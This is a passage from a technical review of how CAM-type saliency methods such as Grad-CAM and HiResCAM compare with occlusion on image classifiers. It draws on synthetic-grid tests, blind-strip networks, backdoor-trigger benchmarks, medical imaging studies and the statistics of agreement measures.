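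The 2022 paper uses only images that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. It places a second image of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner to expose methods that mark whatever looks like the class. Each method produced 2,000 maps. The paper tests VGG11 and ResNet-18. An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), adds five convolutional networks, with similar results.

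Occlusion in the image was close to perfect. Covering a tile that gives the head no input does not change the output, so the tile's score is exactly zero. The only errors come from occluding squares that straddle a border between tiles. Rao and colleagues moved a 16-pixel square 8 pixels at a time, so a straddling square reached at most 8 pixels into a neighbouring tile 224 pixels wide.

At the last convolutional layer, the window covered 5 by 5 cells and moved 2 cells at a time, and localisation was slightly worse. In a ResNet each tile has only 7 by 7 cells at that layer, so a window that starts in a tile's last column covers four columns of the next tile and assigns importance to them too.

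Occlusion's good result provides little evidence about which fill value to use. Covering a disconnected tile leaves the score unchanged whether the square is black, grey or blurred, and any credit inside the correct tile counts as right, even when it comes from the network's reaction to the square itself. RISE, another removal method, did poorly at every layer because its random masks often cover parts of several tiles at once, which then share the credit.

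### Why Grad-CAM credits the hidden tile

At the last layer, Grad-CAM marked both images of the repeated class, although the head received input from only one of them. The same error occurs in a small example where each tile has one cell, one channel responds to dogs, and the head is connected to the top-left tile with a weight of 1.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
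| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient of the logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when zeroed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and applies this weight across the whole channel, so the hidden dog gets half of the credit and the localisation score is 0.5. Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM also use one weight per channel and showed the same error in the experiments. Methods that multiply each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, localised almost perfectly.

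The mistake depends on how the test changes the network. In an unmodified ResNet, one head pools over the whole grid and gives every cell of a channel the same weight, so both dogs raise the logit and Grad-CAM is right to mark both. The DiFull result is a reason for caution with networks whose final layers treat positions differently, such as VGG, but it is not evidence against Grad-CAM on a ResNet in ordinary use.

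The extended study also compared the methods on the ordinary grid, where all tiles can contribute. At VGG19's last layer, occlusion, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and gradient times activation all localised well, and their localisation scores had strong rank correlations with one another across grid images. A high correlation means that two methods do well on the same grids, but they could still rank the cells within a grid differently.

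Agreement was much weaker between Grad-CAM at the last layer and integrated gradients at the pixels, with a correlation of 0.30 on VGG19 and 0.16 on ResNet-152. After Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps with a kernel 129 pixels wide, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.48. Fine-grained noise thus accounts for much of the disagreement on VGG19 but less of it on ResNet-152.

### Best and worst cases with AggAtt

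A few example maps can make a method look good or bad, depending on which maps are chosen. AggAtt, which Rao and colleagues introduced along with DiFull, averages many maps instead. It sorts a method's maps for one grid position by localisation score, from best to worst, splits the list at 2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 98%, and averages the maps in each of the six groups pixel by pixel. With 1,000 maps, the groups would hold 20, 30, 450, 450, 30 and 20. The outer groups are small because the methods behaved consistently on most images and deviated mainly at the extremes.

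AggAtt sorts the maps before averaging them in groups, which reveals differences that an overall average can hide. Suppose one method always splits its credit equally between the correct tile and a wrong one, while another puts all of it on the correct tile in half of the images and all of it on the wrong tile in the rest. Their overall average maps are identical. With AggAtt, the first method's average maps have two equal spots in every group, while the second's have one spot, in a different place in the best group than in the worst.

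On DiFull, Grad-CAM's maps credited both tiles of the repeated class, particularly in the best-scoring groups, so the error was not limited to a few images. RISE localised well for about half of the images and gave noisy maps for the others. On the ordinary grid, some maps in Grad-CAM's worst-scoring groups marked other tiles that contained features resembling the explained class. Rao and colleagues point out that the network may have used those features.

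### Maps that highlight a strip the network cannot see

A more realistic version of the same test uses a network that cannot see part of an image. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) presents a proof and an experiment of this kind. It appeared in an IJCAI track for the best papers of related conferences and condenses the longer 2024 paper in which Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared the weights of different CAM methods. Both papers contain the same theorem and scores, so they count as one piece of evidence.

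The network in the proof has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and a single linear layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues set to zero every linear weight that connects to the lower half of the pooled grid. Apart from a small overlap at the boundary, the network cannot see the lower half of the image. They draw the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. For more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ then satisfies

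$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of pixels that the filters cover at that position. The right-hand side is positive wherever the patch is not entirely black, in both the hidden and visible halves, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of filters.

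The final ReLU in Grad-CAM accounts for much of this result. Random initialisation is equally likely to produce a set of linear weights or the same set with every sign flipped, and the flip reverses the sign of Grad-CAM's weighted sum. The expected value of that sum is therefore zero at every position. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the average after it is positive. A hidden position with some activity gets positive credit in about half of these random networks.

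The proof covers only untrained networks, as its authors acknowledge. They defend using a single linear layer on the grounds that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each channel over the whole grid before that layer, so the layer could not ignore the lower half of the grid while using the upper half.

The experiment used a version of VGG16 trained on ImageNet without its last max pooling layer, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells. All weights from the grid's bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer were held at zero. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, 24% of its area, could not influence the output. The network still classified 66.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for an unmasked copy.

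They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one of them in the blind strip. For one set they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. For the other they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another. The scores below are the L2 norm of the map inside the strip divided by the L2 norm of the whole map, multiplied by 100. A perfect map scores 0, and a completely even map would score about 49.

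| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM get their weights by removal rather than from gradients, but this hardly helped because they still apply each weight to the whole channel, including the part behind the wall. Eigen-CAM, which builds its map from the main pattern of variation in the activations, did no better than a uniform map.

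Neither paper proposes a repair. HiResCAM already existed, and by definition it gives zero behind the wall, because the gradients there are zero. On this network it also leaves out pixels that can affect the score. After software enlarges its map, the bottom 61% of the image is blank, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the score. Pixel rows 89 to 170 are blank even though cells higher up in the grid depend on them.

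Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test occlusion, but the network's construction determines part of what such a test would show. A square entirely inside the strip must score exactly zero with any fill value, while a square over rows 89 to 170 can have a nonzero score. On this network, occlusion matches the true boundary in the pixels, and HiResCAM matches the boundary in the last grid.

### Planted triggers

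A backdoor gives a network a region known to matter, whereas the tests so far identify regions that cannot. To plant one, researchers stamp a small pattern, the trigger, onto some training images and relabel those images as a target class. The trained network classifies clean images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class. A map for that class should therefore mark the trigger.

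Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 networks, 12 each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The triggers were small patches of different sizes, colours, shapes, textures and positions. For 100 test images per network, they drew a box around the most salient area of each map and measured its overlap with the trigger's box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For the recovery rate, they replaced the pixels inside the map's box with those of the original image and counted how often the network's prediction returned to the right class. This avoids the fill problem because the original pixels are available.

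Averaging their scores over the 12 networks of each type gives the following.

| Network | Overlap: Grad-CAM | Overlap: occlusion | Overlap: LIME | Recovery: Grad-CAM | Recovery: occlusion | Recovery: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 56% | 68% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 89% | 75% | 91% |
| AlexNet | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 46% | 74% | 89% |

Occlusion overlapped the trigger better than Grad-CAM on all three types, but on ResNet-50 Grad-CAM had the better recovery rate. Lin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's marked area covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50, but only a small part inside it on VGG-16 and AlexNet. The recovery rate tends to be higher for larger boxes, and a box around the whole image would restore the original picture completely without locating the trigger. Grad-CAM's better rate on ResNet-50 may therefore come partly from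 its larger marked area. The network's average pooling, under which Grad-CAM is exact for cells, may also contribute.

Occlusion's results depended heavily on the trigger's position. With a 60-pixel trigger in the bottom-right corner, its overlap was 0.53 or 0.54 on each network type. With the same trigger at random positions, the overlap fell to 0.10 on VGG-16, 0.11 on ResNet-50 and 0.23 on AlexNet. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the sliding window's fixed positions, which often do not line up with the trigger. They used default settings throughout, so a different window or step might have done better.

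Redundancy may also have hurt occlusion. In some cases, Lin and colleagues restored nearly all of the trigger, and the few remaining pixels were still enough to keep the wrong prediction. A window that covers only part of such a trigger would barely change the score.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that this earlier benchmark does not guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. They designed BackX to give a stronger guarantee. In one version, they blend a watermark into the image at half strength as the trigger. An ordinary ResNet-34 assigned almost none of the watermarked ImageNet photographs to the target class, while the backdoored one assigned 99.8% of them to it. On clean photographs, the backdoored network was 71.7% accurate, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary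 one.

BackX replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with the clean image's pixels and records how often the network still predicts the target class. It also measures what share of the trigger the top-ranked pixels cover. Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on small photographs in 10 classes, on traffic signs and on ImageNet.

Grad-CAM and FullGrad, the two CAM-type methods, generally did worse than methods that compute a gradient for every pixel or integrate gradients along a path. The networks were ResNets, so Grad-CAM probably did poorly because its map is scaled up to pixels from a coarse grid of cells, which cannot trace a watermark. The CAM-type methods were competitive on invisible triggers that differ from image to image.

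Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and other removal methods, which they consider unreliable and computationally demanding. BackX therefore cannot show whether CAM or occlusion identifies the decisive regions more accurately, and that comparison depends on the older benchmark.

In the BackX tests, CAM-type methods also located the trigger better when they used probabilities instead of logits, but this advantage shrank as the number of classes grew. For CAM, the advantage does not undermine the algebra for the logit, since the target class's logit may also depend on parts of the picture outside the trigger, and a correct map of the logit has to include them.

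### From built networks to ordinary ones

The masked VGG16 is a reasonably accurate classifier, yet Grad-CAM highlights regions that it did not use, so a highlighted region does not prove that a network used it. This warning applies most directly to networks with fully connected layers after the last grid, since the weights of those layers can differ from one position to another. Trained networks of this kind rarely have weights of exactly zero over a whole band, so the error in practice is a matter of degree, as the distances between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on trained networks suggest.

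Success on DiFull is harder to generalize. The test gives the same perfect score to a map that marks the dog's face and to one that spreads its credit evenly over the dog's whole tile, including grass and sky. Rao and colleagues say the test cannot be used to judge how credit is distributed within a tile. Gradient times input scored almost perfectly on DiFull at the pixel level because the gradients for disconnected tiles are zero, but on the ordinary grid its positive credit was nearly as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it.

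Triggers test whether a method can find a region known to be decisive, but they are an unusually simple case. Training makes one small pattern override everything else in the picture, so removing that pattern usually reverses the decision, which is the easiest case for occlusion. Ordinary photographs often contain several sets of patches that are each sufficient for the decision, as Jiang and colleagues found, so removing one region may change little. CAM and occlusion are therefore likely to agree more on backdoored networks than on ordinary photographs.

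## Agreement measured on photographs and medical images

Nobody knows in advance which regions of an ordinary photograph decide the classifier's answer, so researchers compare CAM-type maps with occlusion maps directly, or compare both with what an expert would mark. Many judge the match by eye. The paper that introduced Grad-CAM measured the agreement numerically and found it to be low.

### The original correlation of 0.254

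Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference to test how faithful Grad-CAM's maps are to the network. They covered patches of each image, recorded how the class score changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and the intensity each method gave the same patches. The table shows averages over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007, an earlier edition of the photograph collection that Draelos and Carin used.

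| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion | Pairs of patches in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 | 58.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 | 58.5% |
| c-MWP | 0.220 | 57.4% |
| CAM | 0.208 | 57.0% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 | 55.6% |

Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient for every pixel but drops negative signals during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting pixel map by the Grad-CAM map. The c-MWP method passes the class score backward through the network as probabilities.

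The last column converts each correlation $\rho$ into the chance that both maps put two randomly chosen patches in the same order. If the scores are jointly normal, this chance is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\Big(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\Big)$$

Two unrelated maps would reach 50%, so Grad-CAM is 8.5 percentage points above chance. The average also doesn't show how much the correlation varies between images. All of them could be near 0.25, or half could be at 0.7 and the other half at −0.2.

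Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was closer to occlusion than three of the four other methods, by a small margin. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods. They also describe the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps of a cat-and-dog picture as very similar. That description can also be accurate, because a viewer mostly compares the brightest spots, while a rank correlation counts every patch equally. In a separate test on a network that answers questions about images, they found a correlation of 0.136 between Grad-CAM and maps of where people had looked.

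The figure for CAM (0.208) almost certainly comes from a different network than the figure for Grad-CAM (0.254). Selvaraju and colleagues tested the visualisations on VGG-16 and AlexNet, which end in several fully connected layers, so CAM cannot be computed on them. For their localisation test, they used a VGG-16 with average pooling in place of those layers, and its classification error was 33.4% instead of 30.4%. They do not state which network produced the occlusion maps that they compared with CAM. On a single pooled network, Grad-CAM and CAM would differ only through the final ReLU, so the gap probably reflects a change of network more than an advantage of gradients over weights.

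### Terrain photographs

Some of the disagreement is easy to see in pictures that contain the same evidence several times. In *Explainable GeoAI*, Hsu and Li (2023) trained a VGG-16 to recognise eight kinds of landform, such as craters, volcanoes and river bends, in a set of 826 images. They made occlusion maps by sliding a black patch one pixel at a time, and Grad-CAM maps of the same images, then counted how many maps met each of six goals.

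| Goal | Images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks several objects of the same class | 73 | 30% | 71% |
| Marks several features of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% |
| Follows the object's shape | 826 | 76% | 44% |
| Marks the important region correctly | 826 | 81% | 58% |
| Clear despite several high-contrast areas | 207 | 86% | 87% |
| Clear despite low contrast with the background | 152 | 82% | 78% |

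If Grad-CAM marks several objects in 71% of the images and occlusion does so in 30%, the two maps must differ on this point in at least 41% of the images.

In one picture of several volcanoes, occlusion marked only one of them as important. Hsu and Li explain that one object can be enough to saturate the output, so covering another changes nothing. They measured the effect of occlusion on the probability, which was 1.00 for "volcano" in this picture, so part of the saturation probably came from the softmax. The logit might have fallen visibly even though the probability did not.

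Grad-CAM did worse on shape because its grid is coarse, so it drew an oval crater as a circle. In a picture of sand dunes, it marked the area around the dunes instead of the dunes. Hsu and Li blame discontinuous gradients, but a more likely cause is that Grad-CAM averages the gradients of VGG-16's fully connected layers. The network may also have used the area around the dunes. Hsu and Li would still have counted the map as wrong, because they judged a map correct when it marked the labelled object.

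### The prostate study

Krebs and colleagues used occlusion to explain a prostate cancer detector, and they measured agreement because they wanted a faster method that pathologists could use instead. Their test set has 87 biopsy slides from 10 patients, and 37 of the slides contain cancer. They cut the slides into overlapping tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The network, a VGG-16 that ends in global max pooling and one linear layer, predicts whether the central quarter of a tile contains cancerous tissue. It classified every test slide correctly.

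One study compared occlusion with CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM and Composite-LRP. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that averages the gradients in a more elaborate way. Composite-LRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses fixed rules to pass the classifier's score back to the pixels. HiResCAM was about 13 times as fast as occlusion.

Krebs and colleagues measured agreement with the Weighting Game, which computes the share of a map's total credit that falls inside a reference region. With the occlusion map as the reference, HiResCAM's shares were consistently high. They were surprised that Grad-CAM++ resembled occlusion clearly more than CAM did. They present these results as curves and give no correlation coefficient, so the results can't be compared with the 0.254 for photographs.

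Max pooling probably explains HiResCAM's result. HiResCAM and zeroing cells in the last grid both score a cell zero unless it is the maximum of some channel, whereas CAM gives credit wherever a weighted channel is active. Krebs and colleagues also saw that CAM's maps covered a larger share of the tile.

The Weighting Game favours small highlights. If occlusion marks a region of ten cells, a map that puts all its credit on one of them scores 1, although it misses the other nine. A map that spreads its credit evenly over all ten and five neighbouring cells outside the region scores 0.67. This bias may explain some of HiResCAM's lead over CAM.

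Krebs and colleagues used the same measure to compare the areas each method highlighted with a pathologist's outlines of the cancerous tissue. Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM did best, especially when the measure included weakly highlighted areas. CAM did as well as Grad-CAM++ when only the most strongly highlighted areas counted.

They then gave the CAM and HiResCAM maps of all 87 slides to a pathologist, Rudolf Nenutil, but withheld the occlusion maps to avoid influencing him. He found that both methods detected the tissue patterns that indicate cancer, and CAM also detected patterns of healthy tissue. CAM was more sensitive to densely packed nuclei, while HiResCAM was more sensitive to single chains of nuclei and to large nuclei with a halo, which, he wrote, "results in much more false positive labels".

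The team still chose HiResCAM as the best replacement. The remark does not show whether the map or the network was at fault, because a faithful map should mark chains of nuclei in healthy tissue if the network responds to them. The assessment also comes from one expert, who had co-written the earlier study that explained this network with occlusion, and it includes no counts.

### Occlusion as reference, removal as judge

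Krebs and colleagues also tested faithfulness with ROAD, removing between 10% and 50% of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked. All three CAM-type methods did clearly better than occlusion, which did better than Composite-LRP. This may seem odd, because ROAD tests the effect of removing pixels and occlusion is the only one of the five methods that measures that effect.

The result can be explained by how many regions are removed at a time. Suppose a tile contains three cancerous glands, one channel responds to them with activations of 5, 4.9 and 4.8, and max pooling keeps only the largest. Covering only the first gland lowers the logit by 0.1, and covering only the second or third doesn't change it. Occlusion therefore ranks the second and third glands level with empty tissue. CAM ranks all three at the top, and removing all three lowers the logit by 5. HiResCAM would assign importance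 only to the first gland, and in the ROAD test it fell behind CAM and Grad-CAM++ at the larger removal percentages.

ROAD's fill may also have helped the CAM-type methods, because it restores scattered pixels better than large gaps. Removing a map's top pixels therefore destroys more information if they form a solid region than if they are scattered, even when two maps highlight the same evidence. This could explain part of Composite-LRP's poor result, since that method assigns relevance pixel by pixel.

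A removal test can also be circular. If it covers a single square with the same fill as the occlusion map, no other method can do better than occlusion, because occlusion's top-ranked square is by definition the one whose removal lowers the score most. Occlusion is no longer guaranteed to do best if the test removes several squares together or changes the fill, as ROAD does.

These results make it hard to judge an importance measure by its correlation with occlusion, as Selvaraju and colleagues did when they treated closeness to occlusion as faithfulness. In the prostate study, occlusion did worse on ROAD than every CAM-type method, so a method that matched occlusion perfectly would do just as badly. Some of the disagreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion may therefore come from errors in occlusion.

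Krebs and colleagues had a better reason for using occlusion as a reference. The earlier study of the same network had found that occlusion maps made sense to pathologists, so a map that resembles them is likely to make sense too. They therefore called this criterion usefulness, not faithfulness. Occlusion is also the right reference for anyone who wants to know how the score changes when a particular square turns grey, because it measures that change directly.

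### Glaucoma photographs

A second medical study came closer to directly correlating Grad-CAM with occlusion, and it found little agreement. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained 20 networks, five versions of each of four architectures, to diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, from photographs of the back of the eye.

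They divided each of 148 test images into seven sectors: six parts of the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the background. For each map, they kept the pixels that reached at least 75% of its maximum and scored each sector by the share of those pixels it contained. They measured agreement between two methods as the rank correlation between each method's 1,036 sector scores.

Pairs of gradient methods agreed best. Grad-CAM and occlusion correlated weakly with the other methods and with each other. As a baseline, Sigut and colleagues compared each trained network's maps with maps from a network with random weights. Those correlations stayed between about −0.25 and 0.25, so they regard values in that range as low. Selvaraju's 0.254 is close to this limit only by coincidence, since the two studies correlate different things.

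The networks' design probably contributed to the gap. Sigut and colleagues replaced the top of every network with layers that flatten the last grid and feed it to 128 ReLU units, so Grad-CAM is no longer exact even for removals in that grid. They suggest another reason, that the methods measure different things and can highlight different areas without either being wrong.

Changing the network also changed the maps. The average correlation between maps from different architectures was about 0.125. Between versions of the same architecture, the typical correlation was 0 to 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. Sigut and colleagues warn against blaming the methods for this, because if several areas of an image contain the same information, two networks can learn to use different ones and perform equally well.

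### Networks that predict how authentic an image looks

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, separated these two kinds of stability more carefully. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures that 25 people had rated for how real they looked. They froze six pretrained networks and trained a small new output module on top of each to predict the ratings, repeating the training ten times per network with different random seeds and data splits.

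The comparison used Grad-CAM and two removal methods. Multiscale pixel masking sets squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around each pixel to zero and averages the three drops in the predicted rating. LIME replaces random sets of segments with the image's mean colour, here 1,200 times per image. The table compares maps from repeated trainings of the same network. Overlap is the number of pixels in the top 5% of both maps divided by the number in the top 5% of either.

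| Network | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap | LIME correlation | LIME overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Grad-CAM's near-perfect values are partly due to the study design, because the frozen layers produce the same feature maps for an image in all ten versions and only the channel weights can change. Stable maps are also not necessarily relevant. The two VGG networks had some of the most stable maps, but they predicted the authenticity ratings by tracking image quality. With quality held constant, their predictions were almost uncorrelated with the ratings (0.01 and 0.03).

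Agreement between different networks was much weaker. Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately among the four networks other than the VGGs. Average correlations for pixel masking were close to zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGGs, and those for LIME were also low. Re Depaolini and Hasson point out that the pixel-masking maps are much less smooth, which may limit the correlation. For some images, the correlation exceeded 0.5.

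The study did not correlate Grad-CAM with pixel masking on the same network, so it gives no new value for the comparison that Selvaraju and colleagues made. It does compare two methods that remove parts of an image, LIME and pixel masking. Their maps correlated at about 0.5 to 0.6 for an ensemble that averages the predictions of all 60 trained versions. If two removal methods agree only this well about one model, a CAM-type map should not be expected to reach 1 with either. The task is different from photograph classification, so this is only a rough guide to interpreting 0.254.

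### Disagreement within the CAM family

Some studies compare CAM-type methods with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) trained networks to recognise malaria parasites in images of single blood cells and compared Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, took the absolute difference at each pixel, and flagged pixels where this difference was more than one standard deviation above the mean difference.

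The flagged pixels formed large connected regions, near the parasite's outer boundary in EfficientNet-B0 and mostly inside the parasite in ResNet-18. Kanamugire and Djoumessi compared two pixel-level methods in the same way and found the flagged pixels scattered like noise. They conclude that the CAM-type methods disagree in a structured way, in areas that matter for the diagnosis.

The procedure makes part of this result unavoidable. The threshold depends on the differences between the two maps, so the program flags some pixels even if the maps never differ by more than 0.02. Both maps are also enlarged from a coarse grid, so any difference between them appears as a smooth patch. The connected shape of the flagged pixels is therefore weak evidence about the parasite. The location of the largest differences is more informative, though it comes from a few example images.

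ResNet-18 normally ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Apart from negative values, the flagged regions then show where Score-CAM differs from the cells' exact contributions to the logit.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi did not include occlusion maps, but they evaluated their maps by removal. They divided 100 images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and covered or revealed the patches in the order that each map ranked them. All the methods beat a random order on every convolutional network. Two maps can therefore both beat a random order and still disagree about a large part of the cell.

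*Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) shows a similar spread for one chest X-ray of an enlarged heart, on which five CAM-type methods marked areas of different size and position. *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning* (Shah, Wajid and colleagues, 2026), a study of fractures, uses Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and occlusion to check whether its network's decisions relate to the bone. Agreement between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is weak evidence that they do, for the same reason as in Fusion-CAM, and agreement with occlusion is stronger evidence.

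### How the measure changes the figure

The choice of measure can change an agreement figure as much as the choice of method. Rank correlation and top-region overlap, the two most common measures, can even give opposite answers. Take two maps with 49 cells each:

| Case | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Same top five in the same order, the rest unrelated | 0.28 on average | 1 |
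| The top five and the next five swapped, the rest identical | 0.99 | 0 |

A correlation of about 0.25 could mean that two maps agree perfectly on the most important tenth of the image, or that they tend weakly to agree everywhere. Selvaraju and colleagues report only the correlation, in both the full paper and a short early version, so their results don't distinguish the two cases. Overlap can also mislead, because the overlap expected by chance rises as the top region grows. Two random maps overlap by 0.03 at the top 5% and by 0.14 at the top 25%.

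Discarding negative values costs correlation. Suppose CAM and occlusion rank $n$ cells identically, and the final ReLU then sets the lowest $t$ cells of the CAM to zero. The correlation falls from 1 to

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{t^3 - t}{n^3 - n}}$$

With 49 cells, zeroing 25 lowers a perfect match to 0.93, and zeroing 39 lowers it to 0.70. The ReLU would have to zero 48 cells to lower it to 0.25. The ReLU can therefore explain some of the gap in the original figure, but hardly most of it.

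Ties also complicate measuring overlap, since the edge of the top region may run through a group of pixels with equal values, and two programs may break the tie differently. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for checking the maps of colonoscopy classifiers, reports partial ties at the boundary in 1,233 of 6,000 maps, and one HiResCAM map with the same value everywhere.

Coarse grids matter most when a study compares single pixels. *NObSP* (2026) reports an earlier test that changed individual pixels and correlated the change in the prediction with the attribution. The correlation was near zero for all the CAM-type methods, because an enlarged map gives neighbouring pixels almost the same score, while the effects of changing them can differ widely. The researchers then removed whole patches instead, and on that test Grad-CAM had the best average (0.606) and Eigen-CAM the worst (0.572).

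*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found a similar contrast between other methods. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score segments by masking them, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 over pixels. The two pairs differ in both method and region size, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from size.

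The correlation for a single image is also unreliable when the maps have few regions. For two unrelated maps of $n$ regions, the rank correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.14 for 49 cells and 0.41 for seven sectors. Enlarging the maps does not help, and almost any correlation will be significant in a test that assumes the enlarged maps' pixels are independent.

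Averaging maps before comparing them raises the measured agreement. In *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025) used brain scans and clinical data from 407 patients to predict how well each would recover. They made occlusion and Grad-CAM maps for the three-dimensional scans, averaged each over five trained networks and over the depth of the brain, and then over patients with the same predicted outcome. Comparing the averaged maps by eye, they found that the two methods highlighted similar regions and that the Grad-CAM averages were smoother.

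For patients with a poor predicted outcome, the maps marked the frontal lobes, which change with age. When Herzog and colleagues gave the model each patient's age as a number, these regions disappeared from the maps. This is better evidence than the resemblance alone, because the maps changed in a way that makes sense when the model no longer needed to get age from the image.

Gradient-based and occlusion-based maps can agree closely when averaged over many patients even if the two maps of each patient agree poorly. Suppose each map is the sum of a pattern common to all patients, with a variance of 1, and noise that is independent across maps and patients, with a variance of $s^2$. The correlation is $1/(1+s^2)$ between the two maps of one patient and $1/(1+s^2/N)$ between the averages over $N$ patients. With $s^2 = 3$, the maps of one patient correlate at 0.25, and the averages over 100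 patients correlate at 0.97.

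## Why a cluster's average attribution does not give the frequency of its pattern

Averaging over many images can make two methods agree, but even an exact average does not reveal how common a pattern is. CAM and occlusion could both show that a wheel adds 2 to the logit for "car" on average, whether wheels appeared in 900 of 1,000 photographs or in nine.

### Occurrence, reliance and strength

Suppose a classifier is given 1,000 photographs of dogs, and 700 of them show grass. The grass adds 3 to the logit for "dog" in 100 of those and nothing in the other 600. Grass occurs in 70% of the images, and the classifier relies on it in 10%, with a strength of 3. "Prevalence" can mean either percentage, so anyone who reports it has to specify which.

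Let $N$ be the number of images, $n$ the number that contain the pattern, and $r$ the number in which the model relies on it. Let $a_i$ be the pattern's attribution in image $i$, which is zero if the pattern is absent or unused. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i = \frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{r}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{r}\sum_i a_i$$

For the grass this is 0.7 × 1/7 × 3 = 0.3.

A clustering algorithm would put the 700 grassy images in one group, and the usual summary is their total attribution, 300, divided by 700. This gives 0.43, the mean attribution when present, which contains the last two factors of the formula but not $n/N$. If only 70 images showed grass and the classifier used it in 10 of them, the cluster mean would still be 0.43. The cluster mean estimates a pattern's strength, lowered by the images in which the pattern is visible but unused.

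### Three patterns in 1,000 images

Suppose a set of 1,000 images of one class contains three patterns. Pattern A appears in 800 images and adds 0.5 to the logit in each. Pattern B appears in 50 images and adds 6 in each. Pattern C appears in 600 images, adding 2 in half of them and subtracting 2 in the other half.

| Pattern | Images | Frequency | Cluster mean | Mean over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
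| A | 800 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 50 | 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
| C | 600 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The patterns rank A, C, B by frequency, B, A, C by cluster mean, and A, B, C by the mean over all images. Anyone who treated the cluster mean as a measure of frequency would conclude that B is typical of the class, although 950 of the images lack it. C would seem irrelevant, although it moves the logit by 2 in more than half of the images.

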